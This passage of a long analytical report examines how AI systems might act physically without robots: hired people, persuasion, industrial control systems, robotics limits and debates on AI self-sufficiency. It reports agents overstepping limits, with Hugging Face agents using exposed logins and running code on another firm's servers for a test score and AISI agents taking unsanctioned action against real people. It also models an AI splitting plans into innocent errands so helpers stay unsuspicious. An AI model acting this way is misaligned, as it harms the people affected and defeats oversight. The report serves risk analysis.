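Even with money, a model can't easily buy from sellers who check their customers or orders. Banks ask for identity documents, and makers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders. These checks were designed for human customers, and a model might get around them by using a willing person's name, but its plan would then depend on someone who may back out.

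### Hired and persuaded people

A person who acts for a model follows its plan and instructions, either because the model pays them or because it gives them another reason to help. The person does the physical work, provides the transport and makes judgements on the spot.

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through a website called RentAHuman. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* describes how people list their skills and hourly rates, and agents hire them for errands such as deliveries, taking photographs or attending events. The workers receive cryptocurrency when they finish. But no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can employ someone, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out.

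The site's early results were poor. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered workers, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. An offer of $40 to collect a parcel from a post office attracted 30 applicants, but none of them completed the errand. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried to find work on the site and earned nothing.

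An AI agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. By then the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator also mentions an AI-managed laundromat, but gives no results. The advertisements don't show that the jobs were completed, and beer delivery is a routine service. The delivery shows that an agent can notice a physical need and pay someone to meet it, but not that strangers will do skilled, illegal or dangerous work for an agent.

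#### Helping without pay

People also help AI systems without pay. Yudkowsky and Soares mention language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and one that caused hundreds of people to turn up in Dublin in 2024 for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. The parade is the weaker example because a person ran the website that published the AI-written listing.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best example is GPT-4o, a chatbot that OpenAI retired in 2025. Many users had grown attached to it and demanded it back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. GPT-4o hadn't tried to organise anyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smarter AI could do if it tried.

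Experiments on persuasion don't settle whether a chatbot could persuade people to do risky things for it. AISI's December 2025 study in *Science* tested how well conversational AI can persuade people, but mainly on political opinions. Agreeing with a chatbot about taxes carries almost no risk, while someone who carries a suspicious package for one could go to prison for years.

A model may also fail to use this route when it could. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the Hugging Face findings, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A reader in LessWrong's discussion of the report pointed out that one agent vetoed a plan to trick people into giving access. The same agent had found the exposed login details, so its restraint was rather selective. Other agents have shown less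 restraint. AISI disclosed that, during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

#### When the helper can't do the job

People willing to act for a model can still fail at the task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help beginners in a real biology laboratory. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of laboratory tasks using either the AI models of mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set, compared with about 7% of the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

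Those models already outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory procedures. The novices seem to have lacked tacit knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like or how firmly to handle a sample. This is the best evidence for the harm claim because it shows that good advice did not lead to good physical work.

However, so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Newer models may be better teachers, especially if they can watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen. The sixteenfold rise in the Remote Labor Index doesn't indicate how much better, because part of the difficulty is the novice's lack of manual skill. The result also doesn't show how much AI would help experts. Someone who already has the practical skill might need only the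 knowledge that a model has, and someone with access to an automated laboratory might need less skill.

#### Informers and accomplices

Refusing and reporting affect a plan differently. A refusal costs the model one message, and it can try the next person. A report may end the whole scheme. Suppose a model approaches people one at a time, and each person has a chance *a* of agreeing to help and a chance *r* of reporting the approach, and otherwise ignores it. The chance of finding a helper before anyone reports is:

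chance of success = a / (a + r)

If 1% of the people a model contacts would agree to help it and 5% would report it, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is 1 in 6, or about 17%. Contacting more people doesn't raise this chance, because the model reaches informers faster as well as accomplices. If the plan requires three separate helpers, the chance of recruiting all three before anyone reports it falls to about 0.5%.

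The model's odds improve if the request looks innocent. Few people would report an offer of $40 to collect a parcel. If 1% of people agree and only 0.1% report the offer, the model has about a 91% chance of finding one helper before anyone reports it, and about a 75% chance of finding three. A model could therefore be much more likely to succeed if it split a plan into errands that each look innocent. These percentages are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that people react independently and that a single report is enough to stop the model. In practice, the police might ignore a complaint about a strange chatbot or fail to find the computers it runs on.

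Splitting a task among several people works best when the steps are simple, such as buying, carrying and posting things. It works badly for skilled laboratory work, where a person has to understand the aim to fix what goes wrong. The objection that people can refuse, fail, notice and report is therefore strong against plans that need several skilled people who know the aim, but weak against plans made of ordinary errands. It hardly applies when someone who already wants to do harm uses the model for advice, because the model doesn't have to recruit anyone.

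### Equipment already under software control

Software already opens valves in chemical plants, switches sections of the power grid, sets the temperature of cold stores and controls the doses of chemicals added to drinking water. A model that gained access to such a system would issue commands that existing pumps, switches and motors would carry out. Maintenance staff would keep maintaining this equipment without knowing that anything had changed.

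The pumps and valves in a chemical plant are actuators, so a model that takes this route still needs machines, which is consistent with the harm claim. But the claim becomes far less reassuring, because these machines have been in place for decades and a slow rollout of humanoid robots would do nothing to protect them.

AISI tests this kind of attack on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, in 3 of 10 tries. Later models are much better at attacking networks in general. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. One way to reach that threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

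Real plants have protections that a simulation may lack. Many have safety devices that work independently of the main computer, such as a relief valve that opens at a set pressure regardless of the software. Operators can often shut a process down by hand. An attacker who takes control of a system may also need detailed knowledge of that particular plant to cause a disaster. Even so, IBTimes UK reports that the NCSC considers AI-powered malware highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, so the attackers usually don't want to destroy the plant.

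### How much harm each route could do

| Route | Mass-casualty catastrophe | Loss of human control | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | Possible, if essential services fail for long enough | Possible | Very unlikely alone |
| Paid work and money | Only by paying for another route | Could sustain it | Only by paying for another route |
| Hired or persuaded people | Possible, even with one skilled helper | Possible | Can't be ruled out |
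| Equipment under software control | Possible at dangerous sites | Could strengthen it | Very unlikely alone |

A catastrophe that kills thousands doesn't require robots. A model would most plausibly contribute by helping a skilled person who already intends harm, because this avoids both the mistakes a novice would make and the risk that an accomplice will inform. Long failures of power, water or hospital systems could also kill thousands, though no known attack has come close to that toll, and repair crews would start limiting the damage within the first hour.

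Loss of control depends least on physical action. An AI system that could break into computers might run copies of itself where its developer couldn't switch them off, and pay for more computing with money it had earned. The Hugging Face agents took the first step when they ran their own code on another company's servers, though they did it to get a test score rather than to become independent. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last. People could also give up control willingly, as the GPT-4o episode suggests in a milder form. They might do so by letting AI direct whole workforces.

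The lack of robots is a much bigger obstacle to causing extinction. Blackouts and poisoned water would leave survivors, and a long blackout would also shut down the computers the AI runs on, which would keep it from outlasting humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the remaining possibility, a superintelligence that needs only a few assistants in a laboratory. It would have to design something far beyond present biology and get it right with very few experiments. The failures on RentAHuman can't rule this out, and neither can the trial with novices, since it tested what beginners could do with the models of 2025.

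## Whether software or hardware holds robots back

To outlast humanity, an AI system would need robots that can do most physical work, and today's robots can't. How soon that changes depends on whether they lack good hardware or good control software. If they lack good hardware (hands, motors, batteries and sensors), a more capable core model changes little, because engineers still have to design better parts and factories have to make them. If they lack good control software, a better model could make existing robots far more useful as soon as their owners installed it. Those robots would then be an overhang, which is unused capacity that a later advance can exploit at once.

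One way to tell whether software or hardware is holding a robot back is to have a skilled person control it remotely. If the person can do the job, the hardware is good enough and the problem is the software. If the person also fails, better software alone probably won't help, although the failure can also come from clumsy remote controls.

### Skilled work at a distance

The case that software holds robots back rests largely on a comparison between machines that people control and machines that run on their own. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Remote control was worth the trouble only where a person couldn't be present, but the machines did skilled work. Factory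 arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they had no vision or intelligence, so engineers had to program every motion in advance.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, doesn't think robots need humanlike hands either. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. A robot also doesn't have to hold a drill, since someone can bolt the drill to its arm.

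Binder concludes that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects behave. The conclusion is close to true by definition, because operating a robot from a distance is itself a remote job. But AI might do nearly all other remote work for years before it can operate a robot, and Binder accepts that current systems are not close to doing everything.

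Ajeya Cotra makes a more modest claim in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, her June 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk magazine. She leans towards thinking that humanoid robots have bad "brains" more than bad bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars did. Her disagreement with Lee about robots is part of a larger one about when AI could keep running without people.

The history of those cars supports her. Google's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but the roboticist Benjie Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. Carmakers already knew how to build reliable cars, so the vehicles themselves can't explain most of that delay.

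Comparisons that keep the robot the same and change what controls it also suggest that software, rather than hardware, holds robots back. Figure's robot did far better in unfamiliar homes when its software had first learned from data on human behaviour. Tesla's humanoids served drinks at a party in 2024, apparently with people controlling them remotely. Understanding AI concludes that the robots' hardware was good enough to tend a bar but their software wasn't.

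### Touch

In 1990, Rodney Brooks thought an intelligent system had to have a body. He now argues that the bodies and training data of humanoid robots are not good enough for dexterous work. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some detect pressure, and others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. No one has built jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry, so most robot hands are still a pair of parallel jaws.

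Brooks also thinks that companies such as Figure and Tesla are collecting the wrong data. They train robots largely on video of people using their hands, which shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. Learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text, but Brooks argues that in each case engineers first put the raw signal into a form suited to human perception. Telephone engineers, for example, had already worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Engineers have no comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

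Brooks's evidence includes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been anaesthetised, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long.

The films also fit Binder's view, because she did light the match. Skilled control made up for the missing touch, although the task took her about twenty seconds longer. But unlike a robot, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, and she had practised with normal fingertips all her life.

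In September 2025 Holson, then a colleague of Brooks, published what turned out to be a better test, a list of 15 household challenges such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. He chose tasks he thought would be too hard for robots with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch. Scientific American reports that within months, robots from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them without any force sensing. A camera near the gripper showed how the rubber fingers and the objects bent under pressure, and the software could infer the forces from that. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says they are at least six years away.

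This counts against Brooks's claim that visual data can't be enough, but it doesn't show that touch is unnecessary for reliable work. Understanding AI, which counts 10 completed challenges, notes that the robot succeeded only 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. Nobody yet knows whether more video would fix the failures or whether the robot would need a sense of touch to avoid them.

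### Wear, heat and repair

Lee agrees with Brooks about hands but thinks cost and durability matter as much. He describes a robot prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heal from injuries like a cut finger. A better model won't fix a robot's elbow motor that wears out after a week.

Reports from people who use humanoids support this. According to an analyst quoted by Understanding AI, the G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, could until recently carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 minutes to an hour. After a redesign, it can work for 5 to 15 minutes and then must stop for 10 minutes. The G1 is unusually cheap, so better-built robots may not have this problem.

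Robots can overheat even when a person controls them. Researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system that makes a humanoid copy an operator's whole-body movements, and the robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes. Other faults appear only after long use. Some robots made by Agility Robotics began to collapse when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had slowly bent over thousands of steps until a cable came loose.

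These problems affect whether a robot is worth buying. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour, working around the clock, would pay for itself in six weeks. A more general version, which leaves out electricity and repairs, is:

payback time = price / (hourly labour cost × share of the time it works × speed relative to a person)

Binder's robot works all the time at human speed, so it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If it instead worked 15 minutes out of every 25 at a quarter of human speed, the payback time would be 1,000 / (0.6 × 0.25), about 6,700 hours or nine months. Either faster software or cooler motors would shorten that, so neither software nor hardware is a strict bottleneck in this range. But a robot that wears out after three months would never earn back its price at that rate.

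Lee thinks very cheap and reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. This concession makes durability a stronger argument than touch for the view that hardware holds robots back.

Even durability is less of a problem for robots that don't look like people. An arm bolted to the floor can't fall over, needs no battery and is easier to repair. Lee expects companies to keep choosing such machines and to hire a person for the small part of the job that the machine can't do. This would lead to a lot of automation that still depends on human workers.

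### What robots could do in 2026

Demonstration videos are poor evidence of what robots can do reliably. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) therefore rated 14 tasks on evidence of reliability, speed, cost and transfer (the ability to cope with new objects and places). They counted only robots acting without human control and judged each task by the best robot of any shape.

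| Rating in February 2026 | Tasks | An example and its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals | A robot positioned one kind of plank while a person did the screwing |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out rubbish | A robot turned a key about five times slower than a person, with no evidence that it could open other locks |
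| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | A humanoid sorted packages for an hour with a claimed 95% accuracy, at about a quarter of human speed |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food | Deliveries to paying customers, but only in small zones |
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection | A fixed arm picked items at close to human speed, in an area closed to people |

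Robot navigation is more advanced than object handling because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

Robots' success at handling tasks depends heavily on how much the objects and surroundings vary. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial laundry clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, but 75% with harder items such as jeans. Jeans require software that copes with more shapes than towels do, but not much stronger arms, so this pattern suggests that control is the main problem. Rivière and Denain similarly call transfer the main bottleneck.

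They worry less about speed because robots, which typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, can make up some of the difference by working 20 hours a day. That requires hardware that can run that long. The review found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery, while wheeled ones last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on rough ground.

Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show that the robot could do the job every day at a cost Mercedes would accept. If 96% were the success rate for each part, a robot handling 500 parts in a shift would need help with 20. At the 99.9% that some warehouse robots may reach, it would need help about once every two shifts.

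#### Language models in a simulated body

Another test isolates control almost completely. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose models control a simulated G1, which can't overheat or wear out. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, each model wrote code to move the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks before they faced new room layouts and lighting.

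OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models earned full marks for steering through a warehouse. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they put only five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, despite a warning that it was fragile.

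The robot was simulated, so these failures can't be due to heat, batteries or worn joints. Its three-fingered hands may have made grasping harder, and simulators model contact between objects poorly, so the test can't show how much a better hand would help. It does show that the best general models of late 2026 are far better at moving a robot around than at using its hands.

### The shortage of movement data

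Language models learn from trillions of words and word fragments that people had already written, but nobody had a similar reason to record the forces and joint positions involved in washing dishes. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that robots need detailed data on touch, motion and physical contact. According to Understanding AI, the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks has only 3,500 hours of demonstrations, about as many hours as a person is awake in seven months.

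Companies are trying several ways to get more training data for robots. One start-up, Shift, offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could record the cleaners' work with cameras in their baseball caps. In China, workers in virtual-reality headsets steer humanoid robots to open fridges and move pillows. Other firms pay people to do chores wearing gloves or exoskeletons that make them move more like a robot. Robots could eventually collect data while doing useful work, but they need to learn from more data before they can do much.

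Simulation is the cheapest source of training data, but it suits walking better than handling objects. Simulated contact has errors, and a robot that starts with random movements may never succeed at a handling task, so training has nothing to reward. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated hand to hammer a nail by giving it points for intermediate steps, such as touching the hammer. That took 50 hours of training and produced an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours and the technique was better.

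More varied simulation may help. A group at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 different settings, and the model trained on them could use a real robot to put an apple on a plate. The group didn't attempt cloth, rope or parts that fit tightly together, because simulators still model them too crudely.

It is hard to say how much data would be enough. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) found that robot performance improves with data and computation along a power law, as it does for language models. In one simple form, a power law for failures is:

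failure rate = c × N^(−α)

Here N is the amount of training data, c is a constant and α measures how quickly extra data helps. Suppose a robot trained on eight hours of demonstrations fails 48% of the time, and its owner wants to cut that to 1%. The failure rate has to fall by a factor of 48, so the data has to grow by a factor of 48^(1/α). If α is 0.5, that means about 2,300 times as much data, or 18,000 hours. If α is 0.3, it means about 400,000 times as much, or more than three million hours. A company could collect 18,000 hours in a year with a few dozen workers, but would have great difficulty collecting three million.

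Those values of α are only illustrative, and a change of method could alter the calculation. In August 2026 the company Generalist announced a model that can complete a new task after one human demonstration. Skild AI soon said its own model could do so from a single video, for tasks up to ten minutes long. If results like these hold up outside the companies' own tests, a robot may need far fewer demonstrations of each new task, although its general training will still need a lot of data.

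#### One per cent of the computation

The shortage of data probably explains why robot models are small. In data running to mid-2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation were typically trained with about 1% of the computation used for frontier models in other fields. Epoch estimated the training computation of 26 models that had handled objects in the real world, then compared the trend among the largest with the trend among frontier models.

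Even 1% overstates the training that went into movement, because many robot models begin as language or image models and Epoch counted the computation used to train those too. The largest training effort devoted specifically to robotics, for a model by the chipmaker Nvidia, used about 10^23 arithmetic operations. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as many. However, Epoch left out several important systems, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their computation closely enough.

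Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train much larger models and so could afford to use more computation on robotics. Epoch infers that they can't yet use it effectively, because they lack data and perhaps good enough robot hardware. So there may be an overhang of unused computing power as well as of machines. If someone solved the data problem, a company could train a robot model a hundred times larger without waiting for new data centres.

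The data shortage could support both sides of the dispute. Robots lack skill because their software has had too little data to learn from, which is a problem of control. But if Brooks is right that the missing data is about touch, companies need better sensors to collect it, so hardware is holding back the software.

### Whether better frontier models make better robots

The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), published on August 17, argues that better frontier models mostly don't lead to better robots, although one might expect them to if software is the main problem. Robotics is only weakly tied to frontier models because robotics companies train their own models on their own data.

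The paper's author, who posts on Substack as ameliakmichael, explains that many robot models interpret instructions and recognise objects with a language and vision model, usually a small one that anyone can download. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion. Once such a model can reliably tell a cup from a bowl, replacing it with one that can also prove theorems doesn't help the robot grip the cup.

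The paper describes ways in which a sufficiently capable frontier model could change this:

- It could control robots itself, or make the larger decisions and call on a robot action model for the movements.
- It could build simulations realistic enough that robots trained in them need little real-world practice.
- It could work out the missing forces and movements in the huge stock of existing video.
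- It could invent a better way to train robots.

Any of these might greatly reduce the need for new real-world data. Robots could then improve much faster than their past progress suggests, perhaps soon after the release of a single model. But the author cautions that good robots may require data that people have to collect slowly, and that coding agents have not yet sped up robotics dramatically. Robot models might also become very good by the current method first, which would make frontier models matter less.

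#### What GPT-6 Astra changed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seventeen days after the paper appeared, and its performance soon tested the paper's argument. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and got a good painting after five tries. Earlier language models mostly gave robots general instructions, but Astra specified the gripper's exact positions. It briefly led the robot-control benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of models built specially for robots.

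Astra's lead was less impressive than it looked. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, also from Understanding Robots, examines RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with tasks that required precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack, and the best specialised models did better on these. If RoboDojo had included a few more of them, Astra might not have come first.

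Speed is another obstacle. Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to think, and it is too large to run on board a robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in tests of earlier models at Anthropic. The models managed 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, while controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83.

Berman and colleagues also paused the simulation while the models thought, to remove time pressure. When the models moved a robot arm directly, even the best completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a humanoid to stand up after a fall. The models handled objects far better when they supervised a robot action model, but the pair still did slightly worse overall than the action model alone. The strongest models did help with tasks that the action model couldn't do by itself. Slow thinking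 is therefore only part of the problem, and faster chips alone wouldn't solve it.

Some of the missing software is fairly ordinary. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by the group Robocurve, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands at once. With these tools, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, taking a median of 4 minutes, and the average cost of the AI fell from $164 to under $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the model stayed the same.

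Astra therefore weakens the paper's description of robotics as only loosely tied to frontier models. The tie is now close for tasks that depend on knowledge or planning and allow a few seconds between movements, though it remains loose for fast or precise work with the hands. Access could spread quickly where the tie is close. *Robot-Use Agents*, a note on an MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot or other device connected to the internet.

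### How many humanoids there are, and what they do

Companies can evidently make humanoid bodies in large numbers. Global Times (2026) reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and that an industry ministry official expected more than 100,000 for the whole year. According to Robotics Insider (2026), the manufacturer AgiBot had built about 5,000 by around the end of 2025 and 15,000 by the middle of 2026. These production figures don't show how long the bodies last.

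These robots still do a narrow range of work. According to Understanding AI, many of those in commercial use pick up and place fairly rigid objects, turn packages over, pack boxes or fold clothes. Companies tend to choose jobs that vary too much for ordinary automation but not for current AI. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse, a robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute and needed a few minutes of training for every new product. The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, with a claimed reliability of 99%, according to Rivière and Denain. Other humanoids dance, serve as test machines for researchers, or collect training data while a person steers them.

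If poor control is the main problem, a better model could improve much of this work without changes to the robots. Companies would then be short of machines, which would limit the immediate effect. Suppose a new model made 100,000 humanoids as capable as human workers, and their motors and batteries somehow let them work all 168 hours of the week. They would do the work of about 420,000 people with 40-hour weeks, less than a thousandth of China's workforce.

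## Whether AI could keep running without people

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, published by AI Impacts, argues that a transformative AI (TAI) that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. Data centres depend on a power grid that people run and repair. Their processors also wear out after about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few companies at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second, but AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict.

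A capable enough AI might learn all this work first. AI Impacts accepts that, but argues that the AI would have to practise, because otherwise its future would depend on skills it had never tried. People would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. This argument assumes that the practice would look suspicious. If companies openly try to automate chip factories and power stations, an AI can practise as part of its job, using materials its owners buy.

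The argument also applies only to an AI that cares what happens after everyone is dead. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. But it acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide and an AI might do the same.

One reader complained under the post that it never tries to solve the AI's problems from the AI's side, and so misses partial solutions. One such solution is to run on a much smaller scale. With everyone gone, an AI would have the world's chips, solar panels and warehouses, and wouldn't need to keep most of them working. Solar panels can last 25 to 30 years without a grid. If an AI started with 10 million working processors and a tenth of the remainder failed each year, it would have about 3.5 million after ten years and 1.2 million after twenty. That would give it time to rebuild. But something would still have to wire the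 panels to the chips and replace failed parts, and the robots of 2026 can't do such work reliably. Better robots would therefore weaken the argument that AI depends on people well before they could run a chip factory.

### What self-sufficiency would take

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone for the point at which this dependence ends. Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra defines it, is a set of AI systems, together with the infrastructure that supports them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly dropped dead. With hardware like today's, the chain would include:

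- mines, including the specialised ones that produce quartz pure enough for chips
- factories that turn the quartz into silicon wafers
- chip factories, where lithography machines use light to print circuits on the wafers
- data centres to house the chips
- power stations and a grid, with constant repairs
- robots to do the physical work at every step, and factories to make more robots

An AI population could grow for a while without new hardware by making its software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Eventually those gains would run out, and it would have to build more hardware. Over longer periods it would also need new sources of energy and materials, ways to cope with the heat and pollution from its industry, and protection against rare disasters such as solar storms.

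Techno-Science's *Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?* treats solar storms as a lasting weakness for AI, because the robots that run the chip factories would themselves need chips. If one storm disabled every machine, none would be left to restart the others. The article cites a 2017 estimate of a 3 to 10.3% chance per decade of a storm like that of 1859, which disrupted telegraph networks, and concludes that a global blackout is almost certain over several centuries. That conclusion is too strong, because at those rates the chance of at least one such storm in 300 years is between 60% and 96%, and such a storm might not black out the whole world. An AI aware of the danger could also keep spare chips and transformers in shielded storage.

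Cotra's definition depends on which machines are in place as well as on what AI can do. If an AI could run every power station but people still ran them, it would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the delay between AI being able to do the work and actually doing it to be short, because AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay the rest of the chain by more than a couple of years once AI had the ability.

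### Ten years or fifty

In a June 2026 debate with Lee, Cotra forecast that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee put the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee expects humanoid robots to spread slowly, as delivery robots have. Around 2020 he wrote about Starship, a company whose robots, simple boxes on wheels, carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he thought such machines would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects repairs, human labour and thin profits. He expects a similar delay for humanoids, which are much harder to build and maintain.

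Cotra's forecast depends heavily on AI speeding up its own development. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she predicts that within a couple of years AI agents will be able to make some progress in AI research without people. A couple of years after that, she thinks, they could matter more to the research than people do. The resulting systems could learn new skills, including mining and chipmaking, from far less data than current AI needs. If she is right, Starship's history is a poor guide, because people did that engineering at human speed. If AI research doesn't accelerate, her ten-year forecast loses much of its support.

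Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without many robots, because a superintelligent system could direct people and machines in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts this would be quick. He notes that aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building an artificial bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and can land on a branch. He agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. Progress on this route would not show up in robot sales or factory statistics, so those figures can settle only part of the disagreement.

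### Skills that nobody wrote down

Lee's strongest argument concerns tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

The people left behind in Lee's example have good hands, and robots with equally good hands would face the same problem. AI Impacts likewise notes that most people have hands capable of this work but still find it hard to learn.

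Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on the missing skills, because automating a Taiwanese technician's work is profitable. Cotra also argues that AI may become good enough at learning that it could recover the skills by itself. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure how profitable it would be to replace a chip factory's staff with machines, since this would save their salaries but might not make chips any faster. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more factories, because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. Lee suggested that the difficulty of passing Taiwanese expertise on to Americans might be holding back new factories. That supports Cotra's case more than his, because if scarce expertise limits the supply of chips, companies have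 a strong reason to record it and train machines on it.

The incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the process requires thousands of components, and that there is little reward for automating the production of some of them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training. That prediction assumes AI will be able to learn unfamiliar work quickly.

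How quickly an AI could learn to make chips depends partly on how soon its mistakes show. A modern chip takes roughly three months to manufacture. An AI looking for a fault that appears only in finished chips would therefore get about four rounds of results a year, however fast it thought, although it could test many variations in each round. It might avoid most of those rounds if it could copy working technicians. The vanished industry Lee describes is therefore a serious problem for an AI that kills everyone early, but a much smaller one for an AI that has worked beside the technicians for ten years.

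### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested whether AI could cause human extinction. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, began from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, ignoring whether it would want to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the verdicts on the report's three scenarios.

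| Scenario | RAND's verdict | Main obstacle |
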